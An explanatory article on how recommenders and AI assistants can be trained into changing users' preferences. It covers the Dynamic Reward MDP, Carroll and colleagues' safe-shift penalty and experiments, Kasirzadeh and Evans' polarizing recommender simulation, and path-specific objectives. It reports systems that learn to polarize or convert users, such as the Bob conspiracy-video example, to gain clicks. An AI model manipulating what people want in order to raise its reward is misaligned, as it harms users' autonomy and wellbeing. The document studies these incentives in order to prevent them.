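# Penalizing Induced Preference Change in AI System Design

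## How an AI system comes to change what people want

Induced preference change is the difference between a person's preferences after using an AI system and the preferences that person would have had in a stated comparison case, called the baseline. The baseline may be the person's earlier preferences, a world without the system, or a trusted default system. Such changes can come from recommender systems, which pick the posts, videos or articles a user sees, and from chatbots and assistants that advise one person over weeks or months. Developers train most of these systems to satisfy their users, and a system can score well at that either by supplying what people want or by leading them to want what is easy to supply. Since about 2021, several researchers have proposed penalizing the second method, or removing the gain from it, by judging the system by the person's counterfactual preferences,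 meaning those the person would have had under the baseline.

### A news recommender

A service that shows a reader one article after another has a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose each article based on what it has observed, such as the reader's earlier clicks. A reward function scores outcomes or actions. Commercial recommenders usually base theirs on engagement, for instance one point per click, but in the theory of preference change the term refers to how a person in a given state of mind would score what the system does. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps that count when an action is scored during training. If the reward is clicks and the horizon is one, the best article is the one the reader is most likely to click now. With a horizon of thirty, an article the reader will probably ignore can still be the best choice if it makes clicks on the next twenty-nine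 more likely.

A long horizon matters because some tastes lead to more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons: the service may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste may lead to more engagement than a mild one. In slides for a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues place readers on a line from dry journalism to sensationalized news. Suppose that readers at the dry end click one article in five, and readers at the sensational end click three in five. A policy with a long horizon then gains by moving a reader toward the sensational end, even if she ignores many articles on the way. A policy with a horizon of one gains nothing from the move, because it counts only the next click and the extra clicks come later.

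The same incentive can arise in an AI assistant. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may score better by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. In the example, Alice ends up eating badly but is truly content.

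### Wants, beliefs and moods in one signal

People change their choices for many reasons, and only some of those are changes in preference. A reader may click on fewer election stories because she has lost interest in politics, or because she now believes the result is settled, is in low spirits, or has already read six that day. The click log looks the same in every case. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who have just joined a media platform and have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because he cares about politics and the other because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but an article on federal politics will probably appeal only to the first.

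Any method that infers preferences from behaviour needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices. The most common is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to them, so that better options are more likely and mistakes are random noise. In practice, these methods also assume that the person has full information. They misread any other influence on a person's choices as part of that person's preferences. In examples that Carroll and colleagues collect from the literature, such a method may conclude that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, or that a man who eats a donut he had sworn off wanted it all along.

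Researchers have dealt with this mixture in different ways. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues treat preferences as one component of a larger internal state and infer them from clicks using an assumed choice rule, so their estimates depend on how well that rule fits. Their 2024 paper does not try to separate preferences from the rest. It uses the term "cognitive state" for everything inside a person that affects how they would evaluate an action: preferences, beliefs, emotions and passing appetites. Carroll and colleagues do say that a new belief or a full stomach should generally not count as a change in someone's reward function, but existing methods cannot reliably separate these factors. Even if they could, a designer who modelled beliefs separately would still have to choose an objective under which the system could not raise its score by deceiving the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans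 use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Much of what this literature describes as preference change is therefore a change in some mixture of preferences and other factors such as beliefs, and a result about the mixture need not hold for preferences in the strict sense.

### Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes

The usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over a horizon of H steps. The model assumes that R stays fixed, which is harmless when R is the score in a game but plainly false when R stands for what a person thinks of the system over several years.

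Carroll and colleagues relax this assumption with the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. They add Θ, the set of cognitive states the person might be in. Each state θ in Θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can earn a high reward when the person is in one state and a low reward when they are in another. The transition function becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ). The system's action at time t therefore affects both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, which determines the reward function used to evaluate the next action.

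The definition doesn't specify which θ should score each step. The designer has to specify that separately, through a utility function U over whole trajectories, and the choice is morally significant. Carroll and colleagues call the process "normatively ambiguous" when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. They argue that the designer can't avoid the choice by treating θ as another fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. Either that function scores each step according to the person's cognitive state at that moment, which is already a contestable choice of U, or the designer still has to decide which θ should do the scoring.

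Saying that a system has influenced someone requires a baseline for comparison. The formalism's baseline is an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Three definitions follow from it.

- The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ when the system follows π_noop.
- A policy π *influences* the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution: P(θ-sequence | π) ≠ P(θ-sequence | π_noop).
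- An objective U creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under U influences the reward function in this sense.

Under these definitions, a person's preferences can change a great deal without the system influencing them, provided they would have changed in the same way had the system stayed idle. But a system does influence someone if it keeps their preferences fixed when they would otherwise have changed. The last definition requires influence under every optimal policy, so if even one optimal policy leaves the natural evolution of preferences alone, there is no influence incentive, whatever the deployed system does. The choice of baseline depends on what "doing nothing" could mean for a live recommender, which is a hard question.

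### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the central example from Carroll and colleagues, a person named Bob can be in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores every showing at −100, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he scores every showing at +100, even if he were to stop believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

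Now suppose that the designer picks what seems a humane objective and adds up how satisfied Bob is at each moment. This is the real-time reward objective:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

This objective scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Recommenders that maximize total clicks come close to it in practice, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time.

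At the first step Bob is still his natural self, and showing him the videos loses 100 points. By the second step he has changed, and showing them again gains 100, which cancels the loss. The third showing adds another 100, and the total keeps rising from there. To compare this with leaving Bob alone, suppose the natural Bob gives that option 10 points a step.

| Steps counted (H) | Show the videos every time | Leave Bob alone |
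|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over H steps, the first policy earns 100(H − 2) and the second earns 10H, so converting Bob earns more whenever the horizon is three steps or longer. If leaving Bob alone were worth 0 per step instead of 10, the two policies would tie at two steps, and conversion would still earn more from three steps on. Bob's initial objection counts only once because he no longer holds it after the first step. If the natural Bob had scored all three steps, the total for the videos would have been −300.

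A defender of real-time reward can answer that the outcome in the example is actually good. If the influenced Bob gets 100 points of satisfaction from each video, his life as a whole goes better, and his earlier distaste matters little by comparison. Carroll and colleagues reply that this verdict assumes that a person's good is a sum over moments and that 100 points measure the same thing for both Bobs. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the natural Bob, if he dreads conversion, should perhaps object in proportion to the number of years at stake. But then the influenced Bob would be entitled to raise his own scores in response, and the natural Bob to raise his again, without end, so comparing their scores cannot settle which Bob should count. This reply does not prove that real-time reward is the wrong objective. Carroll and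 colleagues claim only that it is unclear how anyone could establish that it is the right one without assuming so.

Bob's payoffs are invented, but the pattern is more general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a class of cases with two cognitive states, no chance events and a one-way change between the states. (Bob's case is a little different, since he recovers when the videos stop.) If the long-run average reward per step is higher, by some fixed margin, after the change than under the best policy that avoids it, then a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive under real-time reward. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is finite and comes early, while the gain recurs at every step, as in the table. The theorem does not establish how often real changes of taste meet this condition.

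### Change, incentive and manipulation

Discussions of Bob's case tend to conflate the change in his preferences, the system's incentive to change them, and its alleged manipulation of him, but these do not always occur together.

An AI system changes people's preferences whenever its behavior causes them to change, whether or not the change serves an objective. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy will have some influence on what its users prefer. Even a recommender with no objective, which picked articles at random, would show some readers subjects they had never looked for, and a few would become interested in them.

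An incentive is a property of the objective, but researchers define it differently. Suppose a news service scores only the next click. Clickbait gets that click but leaves readers disillusioned with the service, which is a change in their cognitive state. The disillusionment does not improve the score, because it comes after the only click that counts. Carroll and colleagues still call this an influence incentive because every optimal policy causes the change. They deliberately include side effects because these can also do harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower definition, in which the change in the user must itself be a means to more reward. Under that definition, there is an incentive in Bob's case but not in the clickbait case.

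Even when a system has an incentive to change what users want, training may not find a policy that acts on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call using a user's changing preferences to gain reward "user tampering". They say tampering is "learnable" when the system can shift a user's preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering only if its learned policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

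Influence is manipulative when it works through deceit, hidden pressure or playing on a weakness. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main selling point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A tutoring program whose score depends on pupils coming to enjoy algebra has a clear influence incentive but need not manipulate anyone. Conversely, a false headline can trick a reader into clicking without changing her preferences. The formalism does not represent this difference between manipulation and preference change. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge a tired woman off the sofa, against her wishes at that moment but with her later approval. This example has the same mathematical structure as Bob's. Many readers will feel that the trainer may go ahead and the video service may not, but the basis for that judgment has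 to come from outside the model, because nothing in the states, actions and rewards supports it.

### From Russell's warning to a simulation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both papers by Carroll's group, brought this worry to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Kasirzadeh and Evans summarize him, he was concerned about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy toward those that bring reward over time. Such a recommender might learn to choose items partly for their long-term effect on a user's interests and beliefs. A year later, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described a broader phenomenon they named auto-induced distributional shift, in which a learning system changes the mix of users it faces to its own advantage. It can do this by changing its existing users or by attracting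 more people who are easy to serve, which doesn't require any individual to change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would find the strategy unaided. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Five simulated users differ in their chances of clicking on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on left-wing items with probability 0.4 and on the other two kinds with probability 0.1. The centrist clicks on centrist items with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2. The simulation has one rule of preference change. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an item from the opposite side, their probability of clicking on items from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, up to a ceiling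 of 0.75. The rule simplifies findings from studies of social media users, in which exposure to opposing views sometimes hardened people's positions. The recommender isn't given these probabilities, only how many items from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked.

Training used Q-learning, a basic method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Large recommenders tend to use a version built on deep neural networks, but the basic version provably converges toward the best available policy, so incomplete learning could not explain a failure to tamper.

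The learned policy had three phases for every user except the centrist. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user's reactions to find out which side they were on. In the second quarter, it showed mostly items from the opposite side, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed items from the user's own side, which they now clicked more often. Showing the opposite side first can increase total clicks. By a rough estimate, the second quarter loses about two clicks with the strong-left user, but if it raises the click rate from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, the last fifteen recommendations bring about eleven clicks instead of six. The polarization rule did not apply to the centrist, who mostly received items he liked from the start. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in the training set and had more extreme or unusually mixed preferences.

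The simulation is weak evidence about people, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it contributes less to understanding how tampering would show up in practice. They built the polarizing effect into the simulation by hand, so the experiment could only test whether an algorithm given only click data would discover and use it. The algorithm did so repeatedly, which makes the mechanism credible, but measuring the effect's real-world size will take studies of actual users and language models.

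Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a crude policy by hand: recommend at random for the first third of the session, then stick with whichever source has done best. It earned about as much reward as the learned policy. They see this as a reason for more concern, because a policy without tampering was available with little loss of reward, yet training still settled on the tampering policy over several repetitions. The crude policy also influences users. Its ten random picks from three sources will include about three from the opposite side, and each of those polarizes a partisan user a little, just as it does under the learned policy. The difference is that Kasirzadeh and Evans would have written the same rule for users whose tastes never changed.

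## Penalizing shifts away from trusted preferences

A recommender that learns from clicks gets the same reward for a click whether the reader already had the taste behind it or acquired that taste from the recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a training score that adds how much the reader likes the items she picks to how much she would have liked the same items if the recommender had not changed her. Content that appeals to her only because she has changed therefore scores lower than content she would have liked anyway.

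In slides for their talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Before releasing a new recommender, designers estimate how it would change its users' preferences. They then measure how much those changes differ from changes they trust, and train the recommender with a penalty for the difference. A neural network trained on records of past recommendations and choices makes the estimates.

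### A short list of safe shifts

Any rule for sorting good preference changes from bad ones would be contested, and designers would also need it in a form that a computer can apply. Carroll and colleagues instead ask designers to specify a few "safe shifts", which are ways preferences might develop that the designers trust not to be particularly problematic. The method penalizes any change that is not on this list, even though some of those changes may be good. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

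Carroll and colleagues' own list of trusted preferences has two entries. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀, which makes every later change suspect. They call this "very crude", since people routinely change what they like without being manipulated. The second is natural preference shifts, ideally the changes that would occur in a person who had direct access to all content, could take it all in, and had full control over how her tastes developed. Since no such person exists to supply the data, they instead use the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random. This removes the system's aims from the process but may be a poor substitute for having no system.

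Designers can use the list to flag a recommender for closer study or to penalize it during training. A gap in the list wastes some of a reviewer's time if designers only flag the recommender, but if they penalize it, users lose any good changes the designers forgot to include, possibly without anyone noticing.

### What the distance formula penalizes

To turn the list into a number, Carroll and colleagues describe each item of content by a vector x and each user's preferences by a vector u of the same length. The value of the item to the user is the dot product x · u. In two dimensions, with vectors of length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles, −1 for opposites. Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t, uₜ her preferences at that step, and uₜ^safe the preferences she would have had under a safe shift. The distance between the two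 courses of preferences is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ^safe],

where E is an average over chance events. Both terms score the same item, so D measures how much better the chosen content suits the user as she now is than as she would have been.

The full training objective is engagement minus a weighted penalty for each entry on the list. Write V for the total value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, V₀ for their value under her initial preferences, and V_rnd for their value under her natural ones. The two distances are then V − V₀ and V − V_rnd. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

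V − ν₁(V − V₀) − ν₂(V − V_rnd) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)V + ν₁V₀ + ν₂V_rnd.

Dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, which changes no ranking of policies as long as it is positive, gives the form used in training:

V + ν₁′V₀ + ν₂′V_rnd, where ν₁′ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) and ν₂′ = ν₂/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂).

In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues give the three terms equal weight, so ν₁′ = ν₂′ = 1. This requires ν₁ = ν₂ = 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, so each weight is one third. "Equal weights" thus means charging the recommender a third of each distance. If the weights were one half each, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective. Beyond that, their weight would turn negative, and the recommender would gain by showing people things they currently dislike. (A pseudocode listing in the paper's appendix adds the distance to the reward where the objective subtracts it. Taken literally, this would reward departures from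 the safe shifts, but the derivation and the results both fit subtraction, so it is probably a slip.)

The formula does not penalize movement, although the word "distance" suggests that it does. Suppose that dry journalism is the vector (1, 0), sensational news is (0, 1), and a reader initially prefers dry journalism. Suppose also that she would have kept this preference under a random recommender, so that her initial and natural preferences are the same. The table gives the scores for one step for each kind of news and for an item halfway between them.

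| Her taste now | Item she picks | Value to her now | Value under her old taste | Distance | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sensational | Sensational | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensational | Mixed | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.12 |
| Sensational | Dry | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Her taste has moved by 90 degrees in each of the last three rows, but the distance is 1, 0 or −1 depending on what she picks. It is positive when the content she picks suits her new taste better than her old one. When the content suits her old taste better, the distance is negative and the recommender receives a bonus. Changes in how she values things she never picks do not affect the distance.

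The complete objective does discourage shifting her taste in this example, but indirectly. No single item can fully please two selves who disagree, so the best possible item after the shift scores about 2.24, against 3 if her taste stays put. This protection depends on the size of the payoffs. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case in their 2024 paper, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek dreams of being a poet but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate the life, scoring it at −10 a step. If the assistant's objective is to satisfy the preferences he would have had without it, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, because the undisturbed Derek still has the dream. The 2024 paper therefore lists the natural-shifts objective among those that can create an incentive to move people away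 from their natural course. The equal-weight objective of 2022 gives the unhappy poet's score a third of the total weight. If both baseline versions of Derek scored the poet's life above 5 a step, the objective would still favor pushing him into poetry, supposing that leaving him alone is worth zero.

### Artificial users with two attractors

Testing the method requires knowing users' true preferences, which click logs don't contain, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. Content and preferences are points on a circle, divided into 36 bins of ten degrees each, and the available content is spread evenly around it. At each step the recommender chooses a slate, a mixture of content centered on some part of the circle, and the user picks one item. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by exp(β × value). This is the Boltzmann rule again, with β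 setting how reliably a user picks what she likes.

The value of β depends on the user's current taste, with local peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. If a perfect match and an item at right angles to the user's taste have equal shares of the slate, a user with β = 4 is about 55 times as likely to pick the match, while a user with β = 1 is only 2.7 times as likely. Users engage more when their choices are less random, so a recommender gains by moving them to either peak, and gains more at 270 degrees. Users start around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20, so the lower peak is about 50 degrees away and the higher one is about 140 degrees away in the other direction.

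The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. After each slate, the user expects later slates to contain even more of whatever was common in this one. If one item type has twice the share of another in the slate, she expects it to have eight times the other's share later. She then tends toward convenient tastes, meaning ones that would help her enjoy what she expects to see, balanced against her enjoyment under her present tastes. A recommender that keeps showing content from around 270 degrees therefore makes a taste for it convenient.

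With a random recommender, tastes stay fairly spread out and drift toward 80 degrees. Carroll and colleagues compared this with four trained recommenders, each choosing among six slates. Two were myopic and counted only the next step. The other two had a long horizon and counted each later step 1 percent less than the one before. In each pair, one recommender was trained on engagement alone and the other on the equal-weight objective. In the main comparison, all four were trained directly on the artificial users, using the exact rules for how those users' preferences change.

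### The cost in engagement

The table gives totals per session, averaged over 1,000 sessions, with standard errors below 0.1. The two distances in the last rows come from subtracting values in the rows above.

| | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
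| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 | 2.59 | −0.93 |
| Distance from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 | 3.10 | 0.71 |

Without the penalty, a long horizon raises engagement by almost a third over the myopic system, but the chosen items are worth almost nothing by the users' original tastes, about what items drawn at random from the whole circle would average. Plots show the whole group's preferences leaving their starting point and gathering in one region. The myopic system shifts preferences in a similar way, but less strongly.

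With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement falls from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent, and its combined score rises from 6.33 to 16.05. Its distance from initial preferences is slightly negative, as in the last row of the news example. This means that users' tastes have drifted somewhat, but the items they pick suit their original tastes a little better than their present ones. Many companies would see a smaller drop in engagement, because Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that most deployed recommenders were still myopic, and the loss is only about 8 percent compared with the myopic system without a penalty.

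The figures also bear on whether designers should keep recommenders myopic. An early version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argued against relying on myopia because myopic systems can also cause systematic unwanted shifts and because myopia artificially limits what the system can do. In the experiment, the long-horizon system with the penalty scores 16.05, while its myopic counterpart scores 12.90. Staying near the safe shifts also takes planning, since a slate that pleases every version of the user now may start a drift that matters later. The myopic system gets more engagement with the penalty than without it. This can happen because neither version aims to maximize the total over a session, and Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized version's behavior as somewhat arbitrary.

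A real company could not read its users' true preferences or deploy a half-trained system on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon comparison with a neural network trained to imitate the users from 7,500 recorded sessions of slates and choices. They used this model in place of the users for training, scoring, or both.

| Long-horizon system | True combined score | Score estimated with the model |
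|---|---|---|
| No penalty, practiced on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, practiced on the users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, practiced on the model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, practiced on the model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training the penalized system on the model lowers its score only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper for anyone who hopes to use the method, because it requires only an ordinary interaction log and a correct account of how people choose. The model is less good at detecting bad systems. It still ranks both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones, although it reverses the order of the two penalized systems. But it overestimates the scores of the unpenalized systems, and more than doubles that of the worst one. For that system, it puts the value of the chosen content under natural preferences at 1.48, when the true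 figure is −1.83. A designer could therefore have used the model to choose a penalized recommender over an unpenalized one, but a designer evaluating only the worst system would have wrongly concluded that its content appealed to users' natural selves.

### How much the experiment can prove

The penalized systems were trained to maximize the combined score, so its rise to 16.05 shows that training worked, but it doesn't show that the score measures anything valuable. Carroll and colleagues treat the score, a weighted sum of three parts, as a better proxy for true value than any one part, and describe it as a way of hedging their bets.

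However, the result does not depend much on the equal weights. If a designer subtracts the same fraction ν of each distance, the long-horizon system without the penalty scores 7.49 − 16.15ν, and the one with it scores 5.28 + 0.22ν. The penalized system scores higher whenever ν is above about 0.14, which is less than half the fraction used in training. Anyone who gives the baseline preferences moderate weight should therefore prefer it, but someone who gives them no weight has no reason to.

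The plots of users' preferences are more independent evidence, because the objective scores content and does not directly reward keeping preferences in place. With the penalty, users' preferences stay closer to their starting point and to their natural drift. The simulation does not measure whether this is good for users. Nothing in the model makes ending up at 270 degrees worse than ending up at 80, and users at 270 are better at picking what they like. Carroll and colleagues say only that ending up there is "not necessarily desirable", and they ask how a reader would feel if the circle were a political axis. The case against the unpenalized system therefore depends on trusting the baselines, which is what a skeptic would dispute.

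The researchers say they set up the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. Like the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the experiment therefore cannot show how often manipulation benefits a system. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute where two of the four researchers hold posts, reported that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", but the study included only small systems that each took under half an hour to train on a laptop.

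The artificial users are also easier to steer than real people because they must pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues call this unrealistic and suggest letting users pick nothing. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who cut back their use of a platform to control how far their opinions drift. If real users do this, a manipulative policy would gain less engagement, and both the harm and the benefit of a penalty would be smaller than in the 2022 simulation.

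Carroll and colleagues give two other caveats about the method. In their tests, moderate errors in the assumed choice rule did little harm to the estimates, but larger errors made them worse. They also use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a person's choices at that moment. If a reader keeps clicking on gossip but wants, on the whole, to be someone who reads history, the vector u doesn't capture that wish. If her initial clicks were on gossip, a penalty based on them would discourage the system from shifting her preferences away from gossip, even toward history.

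### Later proposals

Later work has mostly extended the idea or offered alternatives, and no published trial of the 2022 penalty on real users seems to exist yet. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, limit the movement of preferences directly. They write θₜ for a person's preferences at step t, π for the system's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, and define the divergence at each step as

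Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is acceptable only if the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget B and no single Δ(t) is above a limit δ_max, so that it can change people neither too much nor too fast. In the news example, all three rows in which the reader's taste has moved would count the same, whatever she picked. Derek's assistant would also run into the limit, provided that the limit was tight enough.

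A budget has the advantage of allowing small changes without penalty, whereas the 2022 penalty applies from the first click on anything the old self would not have valued. But the formula compares averages, so it could miss the effect of a policy that was equally likely to push a person far to the left or far to the right, since her average preferences might not change. Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch without experiments, and leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that the right baseline varies with the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor.

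A penalty may not work without a model of how preferences change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) studies recommenders that can amplify users' interest in harmful content. It finds that adding a penalty for harm to the objective may leave the best policy unchanged if the designer ignores how recommendations affect users' interests. The penalty there is for harm, not for departure from a baseline, but the finding supports the 2022 proposal's approach of estimating preference changes before penalizing them.

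A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, proposes extending the method to AI systems that learn their goals from human feedback. In its example, a cooking assistant could avoid baking a cake by persuading its user to order toast instead. The post raises three difficulties. Data on how people's preferences change may be hard to get, many tasks have no obvious baseline policy, and the penalty would also apply to harmless changes, such as coming to love an exotic dish after doubting it. The post suggests that, instead of relying on a baseline, a person could inspect the changes in the simulated user. A reviewer could then see that extremist material had radicalized the simulated user and reject the policy without having to view the material. Inspecting preferences on complex subjects might require better tools for examining models, and the review would slow training.

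## Removing the incentive to change preferences

A penalty on preference change applies to a reader's new tastes whether the recommender steered her toward them or she happened on something she liked. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose not penalizing such changes, and instead training the system on a score that excludes any benefit it gets through changes in the user's preferences. This removes the incentive to change what people want, though the trained system may still do so.

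### Delicate and stable states

Farquhar and colleagues divide a system's environment into robust and delicate parts. Designers can write a sensible reward for the robust parts, such as the cost of the bandwidth that a video service uses. A *delicate state* is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A user's political views are an example.

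A state can be subtle for moral reasons. For example, there may be no defensible ranking of political views, or nobody would trust a company's engineers to write one down. The reasons can also be legal or practical. The law may forbid a trading program to move a market price on purpose, and a program that can alter the code for its own reward could switch off any penalty for doing so. Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not solve the problem. A news service that counts only clicks can still gain by changing a reader's views, because those views affect what she clicks.

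Removing that gain makes the system safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions aimed at something else are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are subject to many competing influences. This is a guess, and they know of no way to prove stability. A harmful accident would show that a state is unstable, but the absence of accidents doesn't prove that it is safe under every behavior.

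### Paths from action to reward

Farquhar and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to find out whether a system gains by changing preferences. The diagram has separate kinds of point for the system's actions, its rewards and everything else, joined by arrows that each stand for a direct causal influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with one decision allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if and only if the arrows lead from the action through X to a reward.

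In the diagram for a news recommender, arrows run from the choice of posts to the reader's later opinions, and from those opinions to her clicks, which are the reward. The system may therefore have an incentive to control her later opinions. Her original opinions also affect what she clicks, but no arrow runs from the posts to them because the system can't change the past, so it has no incentive to control them.

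The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let U be the reward under an optimal policy, and let U_{X_d} be the reward if X took the value it would have had under some other action d, while everything else stayed as the optimal policy made it. The incentive exists if E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy. Suppose the optimal policy shows a reader an inflammatory post, and she would have clicked on it less with the opinions she would have had after reading a weather report instead. Then part of the post's value comes from its effect on her opinions.

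To apply the test, designers need to know which arrows exist, but not how strongly the posts affect the reader. The test doesn't measure how large an incentive is, and it doesn't cover side effects. If every optimal policy makes readers gloomy but their gloom has no effect on clicks, there is no control incentive, although Carroll's group would count this as an influence incentive.

### The path-specific objective

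The *path-specific objective* blocks the route through preferences by scoring each action as if preferences had developed without it. The designer first picks a default action ā whose effects on users seem acceptable, and estimates the course that the user's preferences would take under it, written Z_ā. The designer then calculates the reward that a candidate action a would bring if preferences followed that course regardless of a. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximizes E[U(a, Z_a)], where Z_a includes the action's own effect on preferences. Path-specific training maximizes

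E[U(a, Z_ā)].

Every candidate action is now evaluated against the same preferences, so the system can raise its score only by affecting the robust part of the world. To estimate Z_ā, designers can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freeze the user's preferences at their present values. With any of these methods, the estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because the system could then raise its score by influencing the preferences used to calculate it.

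This objective closely resembles the safe-shift penalty. If designers raise the penalty until the user's current preferences drop out of the formula, the formula scores the system only by her baseline preferences. Under the penalty, however, the user still picks an item according to her current preferences, while under the path-specific objective her baseline preferences also determine what she picks. Carroll and colleagues place both proposals in the same family, and both can lead an assistant to push Derek, the reluctant poet, into a life he will hate.

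### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person standing beside a river blocks the short route, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
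| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Push the person | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent evaluates each plan as if the person stayed on the path, so the short way stays blocked in its evaluation even after a push. It therefore takes the long way and earns 1. To check the result, Farquhar and colleagues add a penalty of 11 for pushing, which neither agent had in training. The ordinary agent then scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1. In this example, the designers could have put the penalty into the reward, but the method is meant for delicate states for which nobody can write such a penalty.

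In a variant of the example, the agent has a 10 percent chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because at each decision it starts from where the person actually is. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for its accidental pushes.

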